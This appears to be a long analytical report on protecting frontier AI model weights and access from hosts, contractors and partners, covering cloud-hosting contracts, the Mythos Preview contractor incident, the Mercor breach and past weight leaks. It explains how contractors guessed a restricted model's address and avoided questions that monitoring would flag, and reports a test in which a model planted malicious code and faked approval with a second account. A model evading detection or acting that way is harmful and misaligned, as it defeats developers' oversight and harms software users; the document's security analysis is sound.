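| Damages | Makes the host pay for a theft | Not mentioned | Common, but often limited to about a year's fees |
| Termination | Lets either side leave | Yes, on 90 days' notice after an initial period | Varies widely |

Ownership settles who is in the right after a theft, but it does not help Anthropic detect one. A ban on copying does not help either unless Anthropic can check compliance. The ban also has to cover copies the host could make for innocent reasons, such as a snapshot of a server's memory that an engineer saves to investigate a crash.

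American nuclear plants must be able to inspect their contractors without notice. But SpaceX is a competitor and would have good reason to refuse Anthropic's inspectors at Colossus II, where they might learn how it trains Grok. An independent auditor could examine the site for both companies. Anthropic should choose and pay the auditor itself, since Microsoft's own assessor did not alert the Defense Department to the engineers in China.

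Staff vetting would be practical at a site like Colossus 1, where one customer uses all the capacity. The contract could require SpaceX to give Anthropic a list of the people who can open or administer the servers, to check their backgrounds, and to report the same day when one of them leaves or comes under suspicion. Anthropic could then object to a particular person without running the site. SpaceX would probably resist such a veto if it slowed repairs.

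What triggers an incident report matters as much as the deadline for making it. A host that must report only confirmed breaches can spend months investigating an odd memory reading before it tells anyone. The governments behind Urenco's centrifuges promised to report reasonable suspicions as well. That rule would be more useful to Anthropic than to a bank, because Anthropic could stop sending new models to the site while the host investigated.

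Damages for stolen weights are hard to set. Anthropic would have to prove how much the theft had cost it, perhaps without knowing who had the copy or what they were doing with it. The companies could agree on a sum in advance, although courts may refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment. If they instead capped liability at one year's fees, a common limit, SpaceX could owe up to $15 billion at the June rate, far more than a typical cloud customer could recover.

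The SpaceX agreements give Anthropic an unusually strong right to leave, which it will be able to use on suspicion alone. According to Infobae, its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancelable except for serious breaches that the other side fails to correct. A theft of weights fits that exception poorly, because a provider might argue that it had corrected the breach by firing the technician, even though the copy was still in circulation. Leaving SpaceX would still require Anthropic to replace a great deal of computing power, and it warned investors that failing to secure enough was a significant risk to its business.

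### When theft would not pay the host

A company has no financial reason to steal from a customer if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, is larger than the gain. Suppose SpaceX had a 20 percent chance of getting caught with a copy of Claude and would then lose one year of Anthropic's fees, which is $15 billion at the June rate. The expected loss would be $3 billion, so the theft would make financial sense only if it were worth more than that to SpaceX.

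A year's fees may be too high a figure, since Anthropic never promised SpaceX a year of further payments. Once the initial period is over, SpaceX can count on only about three months' fees at any moment. If Anthropic could walk out immediately after a theft, SpaceX would lose that guaranteed $3.75 billion, and the theft would pay if it were worth more than $0.75 billion. The larger payments expected from December 2026 raise all these amounts:

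| What SpaceX would lose if caught | Amount | Largest gain that this deters, at a 20 percent chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year's fees, June terms | $15 billion | $3 billion |
| Three months' fees, June terms | $3.75 billion | $0.75 billion |
| One year's fees, October terms | About $37 billion | About $7.4 billion |
| Three months' fees, October terms | About $9.3 billion | About $1.9 billion |

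SpaceX's guaranteed income from each of its two big customers is far below what it hopes to receive. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that the June terms firmly committed Anthropic and Google to at most about $9 billion of the $75 billion headline total.

The 20 percent figure is invented, and the result depends on it as much as on the fees. At 5 percent, a year's fees at the June rate would deter only gains below $0.75 billion. Google took about 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads in its own logs, and Anthropic would be trying to detect theft by the company that keeps the logs. Audits and independent records would therefore strengthen the deterrent even if the fees stayed the same.

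SpaceX's loss could be smaller than the fees. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. If a new tenant moved in after one month at the October price, SpaceX would lose only about $3.1 billion, and the limit would fall to roughly $0.6 billion. Such a quick replacement is plausible after an ordinary cancellation, but after a proven theft other AI developers would hesitate to put their weights in the same building. Google might also leave, which would cost SpaceX another $11 billion a year. Criminal fines and damages would add to the loss.

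The fees matter to SpaceX. Its AI segment had revenue of $818 million in the first three months of 2026, while Anthropic's rent at the June rate comes to $3.75 billion a quarter. By the third quarter, one unnamed customer accounted for 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue, and Bloomberg reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that this customer was Anthropic.

SpaceX's potential gain is much harder to estimate. SpaceX said in its prospectus that it expected data from the coding tool Cursor to help train Grok, so it was openly looking for ways to improve its model. Claude's weights would let it study a competitor's work directly. But it could not easily sell a copy of Claude without someone recognizing it, and Anthropic would release a better model within months. Any competitor can also learn something from Claude's answers through ordinary query access, which makes the weights less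 valuable to steal.

Habryka's figures for Microsoft imply a gain of 3 percent of the company's value. At SpaceX's planned offering price, Musk's unrestricted shares alone were worth more than $640 billion, so 3 percent of the company would be over $19 billion, well above every limit in the table. Habryka's assumption that 30 percent of the share price depends on having the best model may not fit SpaceX, whose satellite internet business earned about four times as much as its AI segment in early 2026. Still, the comparison shows the rent deters theft only if the gain is modest. None of this is evidence that SpaceX has tried to take the weights.

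The deterrent also weakens as the contract nears its end. If SpaceX had already decided to cancel, or expected Anthropic to leave, it would have only the remaining weeks of fees to lose. With a month left at the October rate, the limit is again about $0.6 billion. Damages that remain payable after the contract ends would help, as would a rule requiring Anthropic to remove its newest models as soon as either side gives notice.

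Habryka worried about executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, who answer to boards they do not control. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82 percent of the votes after its listing, enough to choose the directors. SpaceX's board would therefore be a weaker check on an order from him to copy Claude, although the engineers given the order could still refuse or report it.

### Why the sum does not bind one employee

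A technician who steals for himself weighs his gain against his own loss, not against SpaceX's loss of $15 billion. Suppose he has a 20 percent chance of getting caught, which would cost him the equivalent of $5 million in lost wages, legal bills and years in prison. His expected loss is then $1 million, and any larger payment would make the theft worthwhile to him. A foreign government could easily afford to pay him more than that, since training a comparable model would cost it far more. Doubling the damages that SpaceX would owe Anthropic would not change the payment he would need.

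Some people would not make this calculation at all, such as a technician whose family a recruiter has threatened.

The contract can still affect such a person through his employer. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a SpaceX employee steals the weights, a 20 percent chance that Anthropic finds out, and a $15 billion loss for SpaceX if Anthropic does. SpaceX's expected loss is then $30 million a year, so it would be worth spending up to that amount each year on background checks, cameras and a second person at every open server. With only $3.75 billion at stake, the figure drops to $7.5 million.

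This incentive is flawed because SpaceX would lose the money only if someone discovered the theft. A manager who suspects a colleague could protect the company's income by not looking further, and FDO had similar reasons to ignore Frits Veerman. The contract could counter this by requiring SpaceX to take specific precautions whether or not anything goes wrong, and to send Anthropic a copy of the access logs as they are written. It could also set a lower penalty for incidents that SpaceX reports within a day than for those that Anthropic discovers on its own.

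## Contractors who test and label: the Mythos Preview access and the Mercor breach

AI developers also depend on many outside workers who never go near a server. Evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, often before its release. Labelers write sample answers, rate the model's answers or hold conversations with it, and the developer trains the model on the results. Both groups normally have only query access, and most work for a vendor that recruits them and sets up their accounts.

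In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected companies and nonprofits because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mozilla used it to find 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox.

### A contractor's permissions and a guess

The group relied on one person who was allowed to use Anthropic's models and software for evaluation work for an outside company, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*, which summarizes Bloomberg's report. The group then guessed where Mythos Preview was online, using their knowledge of the formats Anthropic had used for its other models and details from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people for AI training work.

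Bloomberg's source said that the group was interested in unreleased models, had already used others from Anthropic, and did not want to do harm. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the group asked for simple things, such as websites, and avoided cybersecurity questions so that Anthropic would not notice.

To use a model, a program sends a prompt to a web address, along with the model's name and a key, a string of characters that works like a password. Professional evaluators already have a valid key or login. If earlier models followed a naming pattern, they can guess a new model's address by trying a few likely names and seeing which gets a response.

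The server should still refuse him, because nobody assigned him that model. If it accepted his login for any model he could name, the only barrier was the secrecy of the name. Neither Bloomberg nor Anthropic has described the mechanism in that detail, so this is only the most likely reading.

Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the vendor's environment.

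### What the investigation found

Anthropic described what is probably the same incident in its second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the main findings. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key and used models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for roughly two of them.

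The two accounts differ in some ways. The main person in Bloomberg's account evaluated models, whereas the contractors in Anthropic's worked for labeling vendors. Bloomberg mentioned a guess, while Anthropic mentioned a flaw in a data-collection platform. These details are compatible, since a person could use a key to get access and a guess to choose which model to request. Two groups may instead have reached the same restricted model through vendors in the same month, but that seems less likely.

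Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it from someone outside the company, and closed the route the same day. Its own monitoring had apparently missed the contractors for weeks. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, points out that the contractors came in through the vendor environment rather than the production system that serves ordinary customers.

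Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into Anthropic's core networks. The group could only send prompts and read answers, and Anthropic could cut off that access, which it could not do with a stolen copy. Tom's Hardware wrote that the breach may have "exposed" several proprietary models, which could wrongly suggest that the group obtained copies.

A hostile group could still have done damage with two weeks of queries, by searching widely used software for flaws and keeping the results after losing access, or by collecting answers to train its own model. Anthropic considers that kind of copying successful if someone gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they measurably improve another model at risky tasks such as hacking. Over two weeks, 10,000 transcripts is about 700 a day. A script with a working key could easily collect that many, but a few people asking the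 model to build websites would collect far fewer.

The Risk Report also has an appendix on protecting the weights. According to rud.is, Anthropic lists ten controls there, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how much data can leave its network. The contractors would have triggered neither, because they never asked for the weights and text answers use almost no bandwidth. Anthropic also says in the appendix that sophisticated insiders remain outside the scope of its ASL-3 protections, a point that version 3.4 of its policy had left unclear.

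### The Mercor breach

Mercor's breach began when a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets software send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface. Another group, Lapsus$, then used that compromise to get into Mercor, which it had deliberately targeted, according to Tom's Hardware. Programs like LiteLLM are attractive to attackers because they run inside the customer's systems and typically handle the keys to several developers' models.

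The hackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Mercor's data consisted of records, including the profiles and personal information of job applicants, rather than model weights, though a frontier model's weights could fill that much space. Mercor also handled data for its AI company customers.

Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, other customers began to reconsider theirs, and people whose information had leaked filed several class actions. Meta's pause does not prove that the hackers had its data, because a customer might stop work while it finds out whether its data was taken. The evidence that the hackers obtained information about Anthropic is stronger, because the Mythos group reportedly used details from the breach to work out where the model was.

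To do their job, a labeling company's workers need a login address, an account, the name or code name of the model they are rating, and instructions, which show what the developer wants the model to learn. A spreadsheet containing all of this looks like office paperwork, so a vendor may protect it no more carefully than that. But someone looking for an unreleased model would learn from it which names the developer uses, which platform gives access to the model, and whose login might work there.

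Such records can also leak without a hack. In 2025, Business Insider found that another Anthropic contractor had left a folder open to anyone. It contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. No evidence emerged that anyone had misused it.

Once records like these leak, the developer cannot get them back. It can replace the keys, move the models and stop using predictable names. It can also ensure that knowing a model's address is not enough to gain access, which is the only one of these measures that still works after another leak.

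Tom's Hardware overstates the causal links between the breaches. It attributes Anthropic's breach to Mercor, Mercor's to LiteLLM, and LiteLLM's, allegedly, to fake security credentials from Delve, a company that helps others with security certification. A false certificate may persuade customers to trust a program, but it does not give hackers access to it. The Mercor data would also have been of little use to the Mythos group without a member who had permissions from Anthropic or its vendor.

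### Eleven months without the biological filters

When the contractors reached Mythos Preview, it was running without the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon. These filters, called classifiers, are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic first deployed models with them in May 2025, but until April 2026 they blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors gave Anthropic feedback.

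During those eleven months, roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged, so no reviewer saw a warning. Neither The Next Web nor rud.is explains how Anthropic discovered the problem. Anthropic may have found it during the investigation of the stolen key, since both problems ended in the same month.

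Vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these workers. In a passage quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic admits that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people who want help with known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic adds in a footnote that such a person could probably have been hired, for example as a red-teamer, someone who tries to make the model misbehave. An American nuclear plant, by contrast, must itself decide whether to allow each temporary worker to enter unescorted, even one who stays for two weeks.

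To look for harm, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff in the review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short, whereas real help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks.

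This is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the 378. According to Anthropic, red-teaming was a good job for an attacker to apply for, because dangerous questions are expected there. If only one of the 378 transcripts came from an attacker, a random sample of 30 had about an 8 percent chance of including it. If ten did, the sample had about a 57 percent chance of including at least one. A company of Anthropic's size could have read all 378 with modest effort.

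The point about short conversations is also weaker than it looks. The average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, enough to spread one project over hundreds of brief chats. Anthropic gives a similar reason for wanting to keep customers' data for 30 days, which is that some dangerous work looks harmless one request at a time and becomes visible only across many. A review that judged each transcript separately could miss such work.

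Still, there is no sign that anyone did this, and most of the 50,000 were surely just doing their jobs. The failure matters more for what it implies about how well Anthropic knows its vendors. Its February Risk Report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

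thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also took the correction as a hint of further errors. He gave Anthropic credit for disclosing so much, but noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the report and had not. An outside reviewer could have read the remaining 348 red-teaming transcripts.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Even without a breach, a developer can lose control of what its labelers know. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, then one of the largest labeling companies. Scale's customers included Google and OpenAI, which compete with Meta. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its work on advanced AI and took some colleagues with him.

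Reuters reported that within days of the deal, Google intended to leave Scale and was already talking to its competitors. Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year. OpenAI was also ending its work with Scale, although it had begun cutting back before the deal. In July Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14 percent of its staff.

Scale said that it remained independent and protected its customers' data. Meta's shares carried no votes, and no evidence has emerged that Meta received Google's or OpenAI's files. But the customers also had to worry about what Wang knew. A person who has run a labeling company knows which skills each developer is paying to improve and roughly how much it spends on them, and he takes that knowledge to his next job. The Treaty of Cardiff prevents Areva from learning the centrifuge design through its shares in ETC, but a similar rule would be harder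 to write for what Wang remembers about Google's orders.

A contract could have given the customers some protection by requiring the supplier to give notice before selling a large stake, allowing them to leave immediately, and requiring the supplier to delete their data when they left. The US government has formal rules about who may own its defense contractors, but an AI developer has only the protections it negotiates. A customer that leaves also has to move its work to another vendor. Mercor was one of the vendors that stood to gain from Scale's trouble, but its security proved no more reliable in protecting customers' secrets than Scale's independence had been.

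### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, has tried to set out what each kind of access lets an outsider do. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in total, including staff of AI companies and evaluators. Google supported the project.

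They rated eight kinds of access against eight risks. "High" means the access is a main way of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps significantly, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly. A dash marks a combination they considered not applicable.

| Kind of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponization | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
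| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
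| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The heading "model theft" includes training an imitation on a model's answers, so queries rate "medium" there. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer trains its models to build something similar. Weaponization means using the model to do harm. Access persistence means that a login keeps working after the job ends, as the old accounts did in many of CERT's cases.

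Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative. They also wrote them for evaluators, so some would be wrong for other outsiders. For example, they rate infrastructure access "medium" for theft because an evaluator might pick up signals that leak from the hardware, but a cloud administrator who can read a server's memory would deserve "high".

Suppose a labeler chats with a model on a vendor's platform, compares its answers and reads the instructions for each task. He has query access and sees a little of the training data. Suppose an evaluator tests a model for dangerous abilities before release. She has query access, knows the model's configuration, gives it tools such as an internet connection, and writes up the results. Neither can read the weights. Taking the highest rating from the rows that apply to each person gives this:

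| Risk | Labeler | Evaluator | Why they differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model theft | Medium | Medium | |
| Capability reconstruction | High | Medium | He sees training material; she sees test results |
| Model manipulation | Medium | Low | His work goes into the model |
| Jailbreak | High | High | |
| Weaponization | Medium | Medium | |
| Accidental exposure | High | High | |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | |
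| Access persistence | Medium | High | A compromised tool could give an attacker lasting access |

The labeler is rated about as risky as the evaluator, which is surprising because he usually gets much less attention. His "high" rating for capability reconstruction overstates the risk, because one labeler sees only fragments. That rating better fits the vendor's administrators or whoever has Mercor's stolen files. His "medium" rating for manipulation may understate the risk in principle. Hurel and colleagues had in mind someone who learns how the training works and then poisons the data, whereas a labeler writes some of that data himself. In practice, one labeler among 50,000 has little influence unless many of them cooperate or nobody checks their work.

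The "high" rating for jailbreaks assumes the model has safeguards to get around. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, the biological filters were already off, and evaluators often need a model with reduced safeguards to measure what it can do. The danger from people with this kind of access depends mainly on who they are and whether anyone reads their conversations.

The matrix leaves out how many people have each kind of access, so a few dozen evaluators at known organizations get the same rating for queries as 50,000 labelers at vendors. Habryka was alarmed that 2,000 to 3,000 people might be able to reach Claude's weights. Far more people had unfiltered access to the models, although each could do much less with it than someone with the weights.

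Hurel and colleagues also recommend controls for each risk. Those that fit the Mythos case include access points limited to a defined task, logins that expire automatically, monitoring for unusual activity, and a check of the outside organization's security before it gets access. Limiting access to a defined task would have mattered most. If the contractors' key had worked only for the models they were supposed to rate, knowing where Mythos Preview was would not have helped them.

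The model itself can also put evaluators' work at risk, which Hurel and colleagues mostly left aside to concentrate on people. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test 122 times on several models with internet access. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets online, according to rud.is. Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model running without its normal safeguards, took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to fake approval of the change. Hackers got into Mercor through another open-source project, LiteLLM.

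Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. This request does not clearly cover a labeling vendor whose workers only rate answers, although contractors at labeling vendors gained access to Mythos Preview in April.

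## Partners that hold their own copy of a model

Some partners receive a model's weights and run it on their own machines, where the developer may have no way to switch it off. By contrast, Anthropic could shut out the contractors who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, because they had only been sending prompts. These partners also have permission to run the model for their own purposes, unlike SpaceX, which only rents machines to Anthropic.

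Copies held by partners appear to have leaked at least twice, from Meta's partners in 2023 and from one of Mistral's in 2024. RAND was probably referring to these leaks when it counted one, or arguably two, of the most capable models of the time as irreversibly lost.

### LLaMA, 2023

Meta (2023) released LLaMA, a family of language models, under a license that allowed only noncommercial research. From February 24, 2023, researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organizations could apply to Meta for the weights and download them if approved. A week later, someone posted a link to the complete set on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Vice called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model in *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

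The set contained four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, they take up about 236 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive. The link used BitTorrent, in which people who download a file also share pieces of it with others, so nobody can remove the file by shutting down one server. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, where programmers share code and models. Meta filed takedown requests, which could make the model harder to find but could not remove the copies on people's own computers.

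Meta has not publicly identified who leaked the files. It probably sent every applicant the same files, in which case no one could tell from the leaked copy whose it was. Anyone Meta had approved in that first week could have been the source, as could anyone they had shared the files with.

Meta's license was little help after LLaMA leaked on 4chan, because it bound only the people who had agreed to it. Meta could still claim copyright against anyone else who downloaded the weights, but it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights.

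In June two US senators asked Meta how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. In their letter, published by the US Senate (2023), they named spam, fraud, malware and privacy violations among their concerns. The next month Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, and let the public download the weights, according to VentureBeat. LLaMA is weak evidence of how carefully partners would guard a model that its developer considered dangerous, because Meta had been willing to send it to many people it barely knew and was giving away a better model within five months.

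### Miqu, 2024

Mistral, a French AI company, gave one of its early models to a few selected customers. In January 2024, a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan. According to The Decoder, it did at least as well in most early tests as Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had released openly, and on one benchmark it scored below only GPT-4. VentureBeat reported that some users guessed Mistral was leaking a new model on purpose, while others suspected an employee or a customer.

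In a January 31 post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The leaked file was a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. Quantising a model means rounding its weights so that they take up less space. At four bits each, 70 billion weights fill about 35 gigabytes instead of 140.

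Mensch did not name the customer or explain how Mistral had traced the leak. The watermark may have identified the customer, but only if each customer's copy had a different one. Mistral might instead have found out some other way, for example because the employee confessed. The contract with the customer, which is not public, presumably forbade passing the model on, though Mensch also said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly".

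Mistral made no known attempt to remove the file. Mensch left a comment on the file's Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader might credit the company, and people kept downloading and modifying the model.

The customer's employee fits Carnegie Mellon's category of trusted business partners, but he seems to have leaked the model because he was excited about it, whereas the usual motives in CERT's cases were revenge and money. A background check would be unlikely to find anything wrong with such a person. A developer could reduce this risk by giving fewer of the customer's employees access to the file, since most would only need the model's answers.

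### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has been the most important holder of another company's frontier models. In October 2023 OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside the company, except to "our technology partner Microsoft", as VentureBeat reported. Other outsiders could only send queries to the models.

The two companies revised their agreement in October 2025 and again in April 2026, and Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026) summarized the new terms. Some of them depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most work as well as people can:

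| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models and products | Licensed to Microsoft through 2032, including models made after AGI | Licensed through 2032, but no longer exclusively |
| Confidential research methods | Licensed until an expert panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Models intended only for internal use or research | Count as research | Not mentioned |
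| OpenAI's consumer hardware | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI can sell its models | Mainly on Microsoft's cloud, for programmers' access | On any cloud |

Microsoft said its research rights cover OpenAI's internal models but otherwise exclude weights, architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models. The excluded items fall under its other rights, which last longer, so Microsoft has a license to the weights of OpenAI's commercial models until the end of 2032.

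Microsoft's access to internal models is less clear. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would not have access to the weights of models considered "research". But Microsoft's own summary lists internal models among the research the company has rights to until 2030 or AGI. Fortune may have known more about the contract, or it may have taken the exclusion of weights from "research" to mean that Microsoft had no rights to them at all. This matters because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased.

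A legal right to a model also doesn't show that Microsoft has a copy of the weights. Microsoft needs the weights of any model it runs for its own customers, but OpenAI could in principle license an internal model without sending them. OpenAI's 2023 statement covered unreleased models, so OpenAI was apparently willing to send Microsoft some of those at the time.

Microsoft can use the weights for more than answering customers' prompts, because the October terms let it develop AGI itself using OpenAI's intellectual property. Until someone declares AGI, models it develops this way are subject to limits on computing power, which are well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time. A Microsoft researcher who opens OpenAI's weights to learn how the model works may be doing his job. Habryka's fear that an executive would order the theft of Claude therefore hardly applies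 to OpenAI's models at Microsoft. The more serious danger is an employee who takes a copy for himself or someone else.

Microsoft also has a financial reason to protect these weights that SpaceX lacks with Claude's. Its roughly 27 percent stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025. If a leak reduced OpenAI's value by 1 percent, Microsoft would lose about $1.35 billion on its shares. As with SpaceX's rent, though, the loss would fall on the company rather than on a technician who had found a buyer for the weights.

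Neither summary mentions vetting, access logs or a right for OpenAI to inspect Microsoft's sites, though the full agreement may cover all three. OpenAI would need to ask specific questions, as the Defense Department learned from its experience with Microsoft's digital escorts. Nothing suggests that the engineers they escorted could reach OpenAI's weights.

OpenAI cannot end Microsoft's license before 2032 just because it worries about Microsoft's security, unless the contract has an undisclosed exit clause. The companies have not said what Microsoft must do with its copies when the license expires.

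The April 2026 revision will probably spread OpenAI's weights further. Before the revision, Amazon had announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI had announced plans to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). A model that runs on those chips needs a copy of its weights there, so OpenAI would depend on the staff of several competing clouds, as Anthropic already does.

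### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory runs an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer, Venado. In January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a deal to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models there, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Scientists at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it.

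That May, an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, for which the journalist Joshua Keating visited the site in January 2026. Carrying the weights by hand let OpenAI avoid sending them over a network and left little doubt about who had them at each moment, but the guards protected them only until the laboratory had installed them.

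At first, scientists used o3 for many kinds of research. Los Alamos National Laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network, as it had planned from the start. Vox dates the move to August 2025, but Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said only, on August 28, that it had happened earlier that year. The work now includes studying how plutonium ages and simulating how weapons would behave under different conditions.

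Venado is not connected to the internet, which protects the weights from remote hackers far better than an ordinary data center does. But the isolation also prevents OpenAI from monitoring how people use o3 or checking remotely whether anyone has copied it, and OpenAI presumably has to make another delivery to replace the model.

Users send prompts from their desktop computers and do not need to see the weights. The machine's administrators are best placed to copy the file. Venado's chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which supports confidential computing, but the laboratory has not said whether it uses that feature. If it does not, an administrator with full rights could probably read the weights in memory.

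A private contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy. The administrators therefore do not work for OpenAI, and most do not work for the government either. But they hold government clearances, which require stricter vetting than a commercial cloud provider's technicians normally undergo. Vetting does not guarantee loyalty, and in 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with official permission to work at Los Alamos, gave the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union.

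Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has publicly described any right for OpenAI to inspect the machine or recall its model. Recalling it would be awkward because disks that have been on a classified network normally have to stay under government control until someone erases or destroys them. The laboratory could delete the weights, but OpenAI would have to trust that it had done so.

Fine-tuning could produce a version of o3 that most of OpenAI's own staff could not lawfully see. Vox describes the records of more than a thousand American nuclear tests as training data for AI at the laboratory, but does not say that anyone has used them to train o3. If scientists fine-tuned o3 on those records, the new weights might contain classified information.

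OpenAI kept more control in a later agreement with the Defense Department. It said it had at first held back from a contract for classified deployment because its safeguards were not ready, and that it was still unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. It chose to provide its models through the cloud, where it could keep running its own safety systems. The cloud provider's staff remain a risk under that arrangement, but OpenAI can update the model or stop the service.

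### Gemini on customers' premises and at Apple

Customers can run Google's Gemini models in their own buildings by buying Google Distributed Cloud, which consists of servers with Google's software. One version works without any connection to Google or the internet. Google made Gemini generally available on that version in August 2025, and early customers included government agencies in Singapore. The contract determines whether Google, a contractor or the customer operates the machines.

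Google gives the customer a service that answers prompts, but does not intend the customer to read the weights. It relies on confidential computing in Intel's processors and Nvidia's AI chips to keep the model encrypted in memory. The commercial arrangement resembles the one for the centrifuges that Urenco's affiliate sealed before installing them in France.

This protection is hardest to maintain in a customer's own building, because a customer that operates its own machines has the physical access and control of the operating system that the TEE.fail attack requires, and as much time as it wants.

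A disconnected site also makes key management harder, because the machines need a key to decrypt the weights and cannot get one from a key service in Google's data center. Either the key service sits in the customer's building, where an attacker can try to break into it, or someone from Google has to bring the key whenever the machines restart. Google could withhold updates from a customer it no longer trusted, but it could not remotely disable a model whose key was already on site.

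A technician at an agency that buys Gemini to read secret documents might want to steal the model, even though the agency itself probably has no interest in doing so. Google would have to rely on the agency to vet its technicians.

Apple has a different arrangement, in which it builds its own models from Google's. In a joint statement in January 2026, the companies said that the next generation of Apple's foundation models would be based on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology. Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and on Apple's own servers, called Private Cloud Compute. The companies did not say whether Apple would receive Gemini's original weights or only models derived from them. Either way, Apple needs the weights of any model that runs on its devices or servers.

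Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to keep users' data from everyone, including its own staff. It left out administrators' usual remote login tools and publishes the server software so that researchers can check it. These choices should also make it hard for a lone administrator to copy a model. The system protects the weights much less from Apple as a company, which designs the chips and signs the software, as Amazon does with Nitro. Apple's engineers would also have the weights during development, before any model reaches those servers.

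Models on phones are even more exposed. A phone that answers prompts offline has to store the weights, and its owner has unlimited time to try to extract them. Google and Apple would be wise to assume that any model small enough to run on a phone will eventually leak, and to keep their most valuable models on servers.

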